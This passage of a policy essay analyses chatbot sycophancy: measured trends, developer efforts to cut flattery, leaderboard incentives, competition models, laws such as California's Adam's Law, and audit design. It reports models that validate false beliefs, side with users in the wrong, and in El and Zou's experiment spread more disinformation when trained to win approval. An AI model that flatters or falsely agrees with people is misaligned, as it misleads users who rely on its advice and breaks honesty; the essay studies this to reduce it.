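That p-value implies a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.3 points. Even at the top of that range, the share would have risen by less than 4 points between the start of 2024 and September 2026, whereas an instruction to be more flattering raised it by 15 points in the experiment. Any race towards more flattery has therefore been slow, at least in advice about economic decisions.

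Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, the friend-like behaviour that the researchers varied in their trial. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 1.21.

Both results can be true because a chatbot can become friendlier without taking the user's side more often. Suppose a user is leaning towards putting all their savings in shares. An older model might give one argument for this and one against. A newer one might give the same two arguments but add that it loves talking about money and can't wait to hear what the user decides. Its relationship-seeking score would be higher, but its share of supporting arguments would still be 50%. The two results also cover different periods, and some of the growth in friendliness may have come before 2024,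 when flattery may have been rising too.

Flattery did not rise with friendliness, even though training a model to be warmer can make it validate more false beliefs. Developers may have prevented this by also training against false agreement. Or flattery may have risen mainly in personal conversations, which Conlon and Schwardmann's messages hardly covered. The researchers also gave every model the same general instructions instead of the ones each company uses in its own app, and counted a little-used model as much as a popular one.

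The survey's finding of no trend in flattery is evidence against an escalating race, but competition could still be keeping flattery at a level that developers would all prefer to lower. In the game between two developers, both keep flattering because neither wants to cut first, and a survey of that market would also find no trend.

### Cuts at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often its chatbot, Claude, flattered people who asked for personal advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found flattery in 9% of these 38,000 conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the 38,000, so they accounted for about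 a third of the flattering conversations.

Claude flattered people in 18% of conversations where they objected to what it said, compared with 9% where they did not. Anthropic therefore trained new models on artificial conversations about relationships in which people objected to Claude's replies. To test the new models, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, presented the flattering replies as the new model's own, and graded what the new model wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and less often on other topics.

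Anthropic cautions that it changed many things between the two models, so it cannot say how much the new training contributed. The test also used conversations where older models had failed, so it could miss situations where only the new model flatters. A cut of about half in one release is much larger than the weekly steps in the bread trial, and it affected the conversations where users are most likely to want support. Anthropic did not report whether people who asked for relationship advice used Claude less afterwards.

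Google has made similar claims without giving a score. In November 2025, it promised answers "trading cliché and flattery for genuine insight" in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, and Fortune (2025) reported that it also claimed "reduced sycophancy". An outside audit partly supports these claims. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or false agreement, and scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (highly sycophantic).

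| Generation of Gemini | Average score with no added instructions |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90 |
| 2.5 | 2.64 |
| 3.0 | 2.01 |

Gemini 3 flattered less than its predecessor but about as much as the generation before that. The main judge was a Gemini model, though a Chinese model used as a check gave slightly lower scores on average. The mix of small and large models also differed between generations. The audit does not cover Gemini 4, which Google released this autumn.

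Keough also found that a short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16, close to the minimum. So developers can apparently reduce this kind of flattery easily, and their main worry is more likely to be how users will react.

Google is the closest example of a developer that cut flattery and gained users. Its app had 650 million monthly users when Gemini 3 came out, according to Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, but it had won those users with earlier, more flattering models. Gemini then put pressure on OpenAI, but people mostly credited its abilities for this, so the case shows only that less flattery did not prevent Google from competing.

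Some users may have welcomed the change. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Uncontrollable and Formulaic Sycophancy from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, one user complained that constant praise was mentally draining and had led them to use the model less. A single complaint doesn't show how common this reaction is.

### xAI's reversal

In November 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.1, which was more popular and more flattering than its predecessor. For two weeks before the launch, xAI gave early versions to a growing share of users and ran blind comparisons with the older model. Users preferred the new one 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that flattery roughly tripled on a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer.

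Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a fall on the same test. It also gave results for two other tests. In one, simulated users held on to delusions. In the other, xAI asked the same question on behalf of users with opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens are real, and counted how often the replies differed substantially. Where the table gives a range, xAI tested two versions of the model.

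| Measure of flattery | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's wrong answer | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Validated the user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Changed its reply to suit the user's beliefs | 36% | not given | 35–38% |

Few users suggest a wrong answer to a factual question, so flattering them by agreeing with it can explain little of the 65% preference for Grok 4.1. xAI had also trained the model's style and personality, using other AI models as judges, and its sample replies are more natural and less cluttered than the old ones. The company may have increased flattery by accident while pursuing a style that people liked for other reasons. The comparison may also not have been with Grok 4, since xAI identifies the other model only as the "previous production model".

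xAI credits better training against flattery for Grok 4.20's greater willingness to correct delusions. Competition evidently did not stop it from reversing the increase. Yet it made no progress on the third measure, where the model still adapted about a third of its replies to the user's beliefs. A developer can more easily train a model not to accept a wrong fact, because there is a correct answer to train towards.

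Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, was selling Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot. Customers who use a model for such work lose money when it agrees with their mistakes. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives flattery rates of 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but these come from a different test than the earlier figures, so they do not show a further fall. Rates so close to zero also suggest the test has become too easy to distinguish between models.

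### What leaderboards reward

Developers compete for rankings as well as users. The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. Grok 4.1 ranked first there, compared with 33rd for Grok 4.

Small advantages can decide the order at the top. Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which a lead of $d$ points means that a model should win a share of votes equal to

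$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Grok 4.1 led the best model from another company by 31 points, so it should have won about 54% of the votes when the two were compared directly. A style that raised a model's share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 52% would be worth about 14 points. Developers therefore have a reason to cater to even a mild preference among voters for agreeable answers.

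Meta gave the clearest example in April 2025, when it entered a special version of its Llama 4 model on Arena's leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena called this "a customized model to optimize for human preference", said Meta should have made the customization clear, and changed its rules. Companies can also test several versions privately before a launch. Critics argued that this could add more than 100 points to a model's score. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and said it would fade as new votes came in. But that figure covers only the gain from picking the version that happened to get the best early votes. A company could also use those votes to learn which manner people like, and that benefit could last.

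Arena's operators have tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that the ranking changed after a correction for the length and formatting of answers. The correction adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma(s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here $r$ is a model's score, $s$ measures a feature of the answer such as its length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favour that feature. Suppose model A beats B 60% of the time, which requires a total lead of about 0.41. If longer answers account for 0.30 of that lead, A's corrected lead is 0.11, and it would win about 53% of contests between answers of equal length.

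*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and how positive the answer sounds to the ranking's corrections. This comes closer to measuring flattery but still misses much of it. It would miss a calm reply that agrees with a false claim and penalize a cheerful one that points out the mistake. A better correction would need to judge whether the agreement was warranted. None of these corrections changes what users see in an app, so a developer still gains from pleasing them, whatever its corrected rank.

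Arena voters may not reward flattery very often. In an analysis of Arena votes published on a personal website, ascl1u found that length and bold text helped predict the winner, but a score for sycophancy did not (p = 0.72). The analysis used only surface features, so it could not tell deserved agreement from undeserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to make that distinction and found a strong preference for agreement when the user held a mistaken view about morals or relationships. An overall average that includes votes on coding questions could easily hide such an effect.

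### Why people change chatbots

There is little public evidence on why people switch chatbots. The phone data from autumn 2025 show how many people used more than one app, but not why. Google and xAI could each have gained users because their chatbots gave better answers, or because people already used Google's search engine or X, the social network that includes Grok.

In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues gave a random half of the participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. This made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot. Saved history may therefore do less to keep casual users than developers hope. However, a month of short conversations is weak evidence about people who have worked in one app for years.

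The number of people who might leave over a chatbot's manner also matters. Before that trial, 33% of the British participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but about 12% did so at least weekly. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. If only the weekly users would consider leaving, and a third of them left, a developer would lose about 4% of its users. The one-third figure is a guess, and the 12% would be higher among people who already use chatbots.

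A developer could easily overlook users who took only their personal conversations to a rival. Users asked for personal guidance in only about 6% of the conversations Anthropic sampled, so even a large drop in such conversations would barely change the total.

### When competition helps users

Competition can help users even if no company shares their interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model several AI companies that each want to influence what a user does. Each company commits to a chatbot, and the user then decides how to use them. In one version, the user tests all the chatbots and picks the one that leads to the best results. The central assumption is that a weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's:

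$$u(a,y) \approx \sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c$$

Here $u$ is how good action $a$ is for the user when the facts are $y$, $U_i$ is how good it is for company $i$, the weights $w_i$ cannot be negative, and $c$ is a constant. When this holds, a user who picks the best chatbot does about as well as they would with one that served only their interests.

The paper's main example is a doctor whose AI advisers belong to rival drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 4, and each company values its own drug at 3 more than that. Company A then values the drugs at 9 and 4, and company B values them at 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 5.5, each 1.5 above the patient's value, so the two biases cancel out. Neither company can win the doctor's business by giving worse advice than its rival.

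Flattery may not cancel out in this way. Suppose that after a quarrel, making up with a friend is worth 6 to a user and complaining to a chatbot all evening is worth 4. If every developer adds 3 to the value of complaining because it wants people to keep talking, they all value the options at 6 and 7. Any mix of their interests then favours complaining to the chatbot. A developer with the opposite bias would help. For example, a company that charges a flat monthly fee but pays for the computing behind every reply might prefer shorter conversations.

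Users also differ in what they need. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can still serve each of them if companies can tailor a chatbot to each user. If a company must offer everyone the same chatbot, it may withhold information that would help some users because it dislikes what others would do with it. The benefit again depends on users choosing what is good for them. If they choose whatever pleases them, tailoring could make flattery more effective for each person.

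In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win approval for their sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A larger model, playing 20 different characters, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the small models on the winners. After the most successful training for social media, one model's posts won about 57.5% of contests against posts it had written before the training. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, despite instructions to stay truthful.

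Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was one model's social media posts, where disinformation fell, so training for approval does not always make a model less honest. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms; for instance, misleading claims in sales pitches by one of the models rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The audience was simulated, but real people chose the trained model's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons, which gives some support for the gains in persuasion.

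These theories and experiments disagree mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the audience. Collina and colleagues assume that users can work out which chatbot leads to better results, while El and Zou reward whatever persuades an audience that cannot check the facts. A programmer who tests a chatbot's code is closer to the first case, while someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister is closer to the second and may never learn what better advice would have led to. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, which suggests they would struggle to pick the more honest one. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce flattery in work users can check than in personal advice.

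## Laws and shared commitments on chatbot flattery

Competition is least likely to reduce flattery in personal advice, so a common standard would be most useful there. No such standard covers the ordinary chatbots that adults use. AI developers have made no industry-wide commitment to reduce flattery, and the laws that restrict it mainly protect children and users of companion apps.

### What governments have asked for

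In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta (Connecticut Attorney General, 2025). They asked for 16 safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and harm to children, including safety tests before release, independent audits and recalls of models that companies could not fix (Attorneys General, 2025). They also warned that flattering outputs might already break laws on defective products and unfair business practices. The letter is not legally binding, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim ignorance in a later lawsuit.

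China went further in April 2026 with rules for human-like AI services. The rules forbid "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

In September, California passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with anyone under 18 (CalMatters, 2026).

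The European Union has no rule specifically against flattery. Its AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but this requirement is aimed at strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

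| | Who must comply | How authorities check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | Nobody, though 13 companies received it | Written replies and meetings | Deadline for commitments was 16 January |
| China's measures | Services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction | Safety assessments, which regulators review each year | In force since 15 July |
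| Adam's Law | Companion chatbots that admit minors | Risk assessments before release, independent audits every two years | Main duties begin on 1 July 2027, first audits due by 2029 |
| EU AI Act and code | AI companies active in the EU; the code binds only signatories | National authorities and the European Commission | Ban in force since February 2025 |

The attorneys general asked companies to reply by email and did not require them to publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguards each company accepted. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, briefly quotes the warning in the attorneys general's letter that such outputs impair people's autonomy.

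### Praise without agreement

None of these texts sets a maximum amount of flattery, as Britain's salt targets did for salt. They also differ on what flattery is. Adam's Law does not define the word, which in everyday English means praise. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has stopped speaking to a friend who forgot her birthday. Calling her the wisest person it has ever met would clearly be excessive praise, but a court might well find no flattery if the chatbot said only that she was right to cut her friend off.

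Vennemeyer and colleagues showed that developers can change a chatbot's praise with almost no effect on its false agreement. A company could therefore obey the law by removing compliments while its chatbot kept taking the child's side. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, that kind of approval made people less willing to apologise.

An earlier version of the bill was closer to what researchers mean by sycophancy, and it was broader but harder to apply than the final wording. It defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and "excessively sycophantic" as doing so enough to impair the user's autonomy. This would have covered agreeing with users, but a prosecutor would have had to show the purpose of the validation or its effect on engagement. The best evidence would usually have been the company's own A/B tests.

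The attorneys general used the broadest definition, calling a model sycophantic if it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", whether by flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. China's phrase about catering to users could also include agreement. But the same item also covers dependency and damaged relationships, and it is unclear whether a regulator would act against catering alone.

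Adam's Law is more detailed on emotional dependence. When a chatbot talks with a child, the company must try to prevent it from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to feel emotion, or claiming a special understanding of the child. These clauses cover much of what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking.

### Which chatbots the rules reach

When China published a draft of its measures, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether they would apply only to AI companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final version leans towards companions. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. It is less clear whether the measures cover a general chatbot, which can both answer tax questions and console people. Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely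 to apply to companies outside China.

California defines a companion chatbot as any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

To comply, a company must determine each user's age and treat minors differently, give everyone the protections meant for children, or exclude minors. The second option would limit flattery for adults too. Large developers will probably prefer to check ages, because the protections for children also limit use to two hours a day.

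*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not admit users under 18. This slightly overstates the exemption, since a company that excludes minors must still check ages and publicly describe how it does so.

For teenagers, Adam's Law comes close to the common standard that the two developers in the game need. From July 2027, every company that lets teenagers use a companion chatbot in California will have to follow the same rule on flattery, so a company that obeys has less reason to fear a more flattering rival. Parents will be able to relax the limits on time, memory and notifications, but not the rule on flattery. Teenagers will therefore have no way to add the flattery back, which may give their tastes a better chance to adapt.

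Researchers could compare how much 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds use the same chatbot after the law takes effect. But the limits on time and memory begin on the same day, and either could easily reduce use more than less flattery would.

### Audits before release

Cheng and colleagues propose that auditors test how much a model flatters before its developer releases it. They call flattery "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. California has since begun to regulate it for children, but no law requires such an audit.

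An auditor could repeat their own test on each new model, using 2,000 accounts of disputes in which the writer was in the wrong. For a model that approved 51% of the time, the average they found, the margin of error would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{2000}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points either way. If auditors tested two releases on separate sets of this size, a difference of slightly more than 3 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. That is precise enough to check a fairly small step.

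Auditors would need new disputes for each audit, because a developer could train its model on the published ones. They could run the old model on the new disputes to keep results comparable from year to year. They would also need to test long conversations. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that flattery tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, which a test of single replies would miss.

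Adam's Law requires an independent auditor to report whether a company has policies for each duty and follows them, and to describe how the company tested its safeguards. The company can design these tests itself, so two chatbots could both pass even if one flattered children twice as much as the other.

The public will also learn little from the audits. Earlier versions of the bill would have sent the auditors' reports to California's attorney general, who would have published an annual report. Under the final version, the attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report only for cause, while the company posts a "high-level summary" on its website. Unless companies choose to include comparable scores, nobody will be able to use these summaries to name the most flattering chatbot, as Britain's salt campaigners could name the saltiest brand in each category.

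China's checks begin earlier. A company must submit a safety assessment before it launches a human-like service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must confirm that the company has submitted the assessment before they list the app. Fines are at most about $30,000, but regulators can also suspend new registrations or shut down the service, which would worry a company far more.

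### What companies would have to disclose

Georgetown Law (2025) published a broader plan five weeks before the attorneys general wrote their letter, and several of the letter's 16 safeguards repeat wording from the plan. Its three authors had all held senior posts at American consumer protection agencies. They list 17 measures and doubt that companies will adopt them voluntarily, because some would reduce revenue.

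Companies would publish the results of flattery tests before each release, log incidents and complaints, and name the executives responsible. They would also release internal research on whether long conversations and saved memories make flattery worse. The plan includes questions for companies, such as how often safety reviews have overridden commercial priorities in the past year and what percentage of training data rewards agreement.

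The question about training data would be hard to answer, because a reward model learns to prefer agreement from thousands of comparisons that nobody labelled as flattering. The question about whether the company has run controlled tests of more and less flattering models, and what it found, would be far more revealing. An honest answer from OpenAI could show how many users stopped returning when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which no outside researcher has been able to estimate well.

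Georgetown Law also complains that OpenAI, when it published figures on mental health conversations, warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". Gradual reduction depends on comparable measurements, because if a developer redefines flattery between releases, a lower score may not mean that its chatbot flatters less.

### Cooperation between developers

Developers have cooperated a little on testing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic reported some flattery in every model it studied except OpenAI's o3. This showed that rivals can test each other's products without a law requiring it, but it was a single exercise, and neither company promised to reach a particular score. The best-known joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, deals with severe risks such as weapons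 and cyberattacks.

Most joint work has gone into legislation. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in early 2026 and dropped it after other groups objected to the process. OpenAI then helped shape Adam's Law, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the discussions. A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed state AI laws in general. Companies apparently tolerate a rule on flattery when their main rivals must follow it too, though OpenAI's support does not prove that it wants less flattery, since the law covers much else.

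### When rivals may agree on a product

If developers agreed among themselves to reduce flattery, they could break competition law. American, British and EU law prohibit agreements between rivals that unduly restrict competition, including competition on quality and features as well as price. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on making diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required.

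That agreement kept products worse than they could have been, whereas an agreement on flattery would try to improve them. But competition authorities can object even to agreements meant to improve products. In 2015 the Dutch authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry companies to stop selling the cheapest chicken and replace it with chicken from birds that had slightly better lives. It estimated that shoppers valued the improvements at €0.82 a kilo but would have to pay €1.46 more. Five years later it found that supermarket chicken exceeded the planned standard without any agreement.

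Similar reasoning could cause trouble for a pact on flattery. The authority would ask whether chatbot users gained more than they lost, and most participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the flattering chatbot. Some of the benefit would also go to people other than the users, such as a friend who receives an apology. Developers would have to show that users were better off even if many didn't feel that way at first. Washing machine makers did something similar in 1999, when the European Commission let them stop making their least efficient models because buyers would save on electricity.

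American courts may be harder to persuade. They usually weigh an agreement's effects on competition, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

A published target avoids much of this difficulty. If a government agency announces a target level and each company decides for itself whether to meet it, the companies have made no agreement, but they all know what the others are likely to do. That knowledge is most of what a developer needs if it fears that rivals will defect. The attorneys general took a similar approach in their letter, asking 13 companies separately for the same safeguards.

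Companies that agree to reduce flattery have less legal protection when a government only brings them together than when a statute requires the change. American courts have long held that informal approval from officials does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Under a statute, the companies are obeying the law rather than choosing to coordinate. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for a statute, as developers did over Adam's Law.

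A standards body can help too, provided that any company may take part and nobody has to adopt the result. The safest option would be to standardise the test rather than the permitted level of flattery. Each developer would then publish its score and set its own pace. Rivals should not show each other their release plans or figures on lost users, because this could help them coordinate in other ways. A regulator could collect those figures and publish only the totals.

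### Objections to a common standard

Many adults enjoy praise, and some would resent a government that took it away. This is a strong objection to banning flattery for adults, but a weaker one to a common limit on default settings, which would leave people free to ask for more. Users also cannot choose well between chatbots if they mistake flattery for honesty, as participants in the quarrel experiments seem to have done. Published flattery scores would help them choose better without removing any option.

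Freedom of speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. A rule against disproportionate praise would restrict a chatbot's output based on its content, and courts are suspicious of such rules. They have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. Courts are generally more lenient towards laws that make companies disclose facts, so a duty to publish test results would probably be easier to defend in court than a limit on praise.

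Governments could also abuse a flattery rule, because an official who decides when a chatbot's agreement is unwarranted is also deciding which opinions deserve agreement. China's measures ban excessive catering in the same article that bans inciting subversion and violating "socialist core values".

Regulators can avoid much of this danger by testing for consistency. An auditor could describe a quarrel between two friends to a chatbot twice, posing as a different friend each time. If the chatbot tells both that they were entirely right, at least one answer must be wrong, and nobody has to decide which. xAI already uses this kind of test for users with opposite beliefs. It would detect the false agreement that Adam's Law may miss, though not excessive praise.

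Flattery is hard to define, and models rank differently on different tests, so a single score would be misleading. A standard could instead treat false agreement, approval of bad conduct and empty praise separately, much as Britain set a separate salt target for each type of food. It could start with false agreement on factual questions, where auditors can check the answer.

Small companies may struggle with the cost. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group for startups, made this complaint about California's bill. The final law lets a company use one audit for several similar chatbots, which mostly helps companies with more than one. Exempting companies below a certain number of users would help startups more, but it would leave flattery by some small companion apps unregulated.

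Those apps are not the only services a standard could fail to reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its internal numbers, and adjust it to flatter more. Foreign services may also ignore a national rule. These gaps matter less if few people would use such services. Suppose a developer acting alone would lose 10% of its users to more flattering rivals, and nine in ten of them would go to companies the standard covers. If those companies also cut flattery and those users stay with the developer, its loss falls to 1%.

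The users in that 1% may be the ones most attached to flattery, and they could end up using chatbots from less careful companies. App store checks like China's would cover many foreign apps, but not models that people run on their own computers. Most developers compete mainly with a few large companies that operate in the same countries and answer to the same authorities, so a standard could remove most of the competitive risk without covering every model.

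## Choosing the size and pace of the steps

A developer that wants to reduce flattery, alone or with others, has to decide how much to remove at a time and how long to wait between cuts. A baker can use 5% less salt and any laboratory can confirm it, but flattery has no standard unit, and the tests for it measure different things.

### Whether a developer can cut flattery by 5%

SycEval, a widely used test, counts how often a model gives way when the user objects to its answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead count replies that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure only praise. They score how much praise a reply contains, estimate how much the user has earned, and count the excess:

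$$X = \max(0, P - W)$$

Here $P$ is the praise in the reply and $W$ is the amount warranted. $W$ rises with the quality of what the user wrote and falls as the ability expected of that user rises. Warm praise for a correct sum is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

| Test | Results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to an objection (SycEval) | 57% or 62% on maths questions, depending on when the user objects | Wording of the objection changes the score |
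| Failing to correct a claim (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 0.2% to 48% across 14 models | An AI grader, which matched people's labels about 92% of the time |
| Excess praise (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% for GPT-5.4, 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash | Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately on what was excessive |

Small changes in a test's mix of questions can hide a small cut in flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users too much in 41.9% of replies about moral questions but only 0.3% of replies about chemistry. Cutting its flattery by 5% would lower its overall score by 0.6 points. Replacing chemistry questions with moral ones in 1.5% of the test would raise the score by about as much.

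The wording of an objection matters even more. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that some of SycEval's objections name the user's preferred answer, while others only say that the model is wrong. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

Giving the old and new models the same test may not cancel out such flaws, because models can react differently to the same change in wording. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the objection to the question, one model gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. These were small open models, and two versions of one commercial model may react more alike. Averaging over several wordings would also help.

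Random variation in test results is easier to deal with. If a model approved of the writer in 51% of the accounts of disputes, a 5% cut would lower that rate to about 48.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need to test each version on about 6,000 disputes, which is easy with an automatic grader.

Developers can probably make cuts this small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI graders that followed different scoring guides. Some guides rewarded values such as supportiveness, and others rewarded the opposite. With the opposite guides, the model agreed inappropriately 36.9% of the time on average, against 37.9% with a neutral guide, a relative cut of about 2.5%. The difference between the two kinds of guide grew steadily during training, so a developer could stop early to get a smaller change. Written instructions are cruder, and *Mind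 the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a 2026 user study, used them to set just three levels, which it calls objective, soft-sycophantic and hard-sycophantic.

A developer that cuts its chatbot's score on one flattery test by 5% has not necessarily made it flatter people 5% less. Syco-bench has four flattery tests, including one that checks whether a model sides with the user against a friend and one that checks whether it plays along with delusions, and scores on the four are only weakly related. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 still flattered people a good deal in tests of personal advice, although OpenAI had reported a large cut in flattery.

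Setting a separate target for each kind of flattery, as suggested for a common standard, would avoid some of this confusion. The developer also needs to check that the model still accepts valid corrections, as Sinha does in *SycoBench-600*. Otherwise, a model that rejected everything users suggested would get a perfect score.

None of these scores measures whether users would notice the change. A developer could test that with the odd-one-out method from the bread research, by showing people three conversations, two with the current model and one with the new one, and asking which was different. If people did no better than guessing, the step would be small enough for most users, and this would be a more useful definition of a small step than 5% on any benchmark.

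### Keeping the warmth

Many users could accept a chatbot that agreed with them less if it stayed friendly, but training a chatbot to be warmer tends to make it commit more errors and agree with more false claims. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on thousands of replies that an AI had rewritten in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and accuracy. The rise in errors was 60% larger when users said they were sad. It mostly did not show up on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

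When the researchers instead trained three of the models on colder replies, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. A developer can apparently make a chatbot colder without making it less accurate. But most developers would want to remove the false agreement while keeping the warmth, which this experiment did not try.

The link between warmth and error may come partly from how the researchers defined warmth. Their warm replies contained validating language as well as sympathy and an informal tone, so the models may have learned to validate false claims too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they do not know whether this would work. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gives some reason for hope. It tested 13 open models playing characters who were more or less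 agreeable, and in some models the more agreeable characters did not flatter more.

Developers can also have a second model reword a user's message before the chatbot answers it. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that three models flattered users more when the users made a statement than when they asked a question, by 24 percentage points on the institute's scale. The second model can therefore turn "I'm convinced my boss wants to get rid of me" into "Does my boss want to get rid of me?" This reduced flattery more than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic.

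The 24-point figure is rough because the scores depended heavily on which AI graded the replies. The institute also used artificial messages and did not test whether people liked the answers. A bare question leaves out the user's distress, so the chatbot might answer it more coldly unless it also sees the original message.

In principle, a developer could introduce rewriting gradually by applying it to only some replies. If rewriting halved the flattery in a reply, applying it to a tenth of replies would lower average flattery by 5%. But the rewritten replies would be very different, and users might notice that more than a slight change in every reply.

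The order in which developers cut compliments and agreement matters too. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced position. People found a complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it moved towards their opinion, but they trusted a neutral one more when it did so.

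It would be safer for developers to reduce false agreement before compliments, or to reduce both together. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users but still agreed with everything could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, although the experiment covered only a single conversation on a subject with no right answer. Developers may be tempted to start with compliments because they are easy to find and remove, especially under a law like California's that restricts praise.

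### Memory and personal settings

Users can restore some flattery through custom instructions and personality settings, much as people add table salt to reduced-salt food, but some use these settings to reduce flattery. About 8% of the forum discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied were about prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT flatter less.

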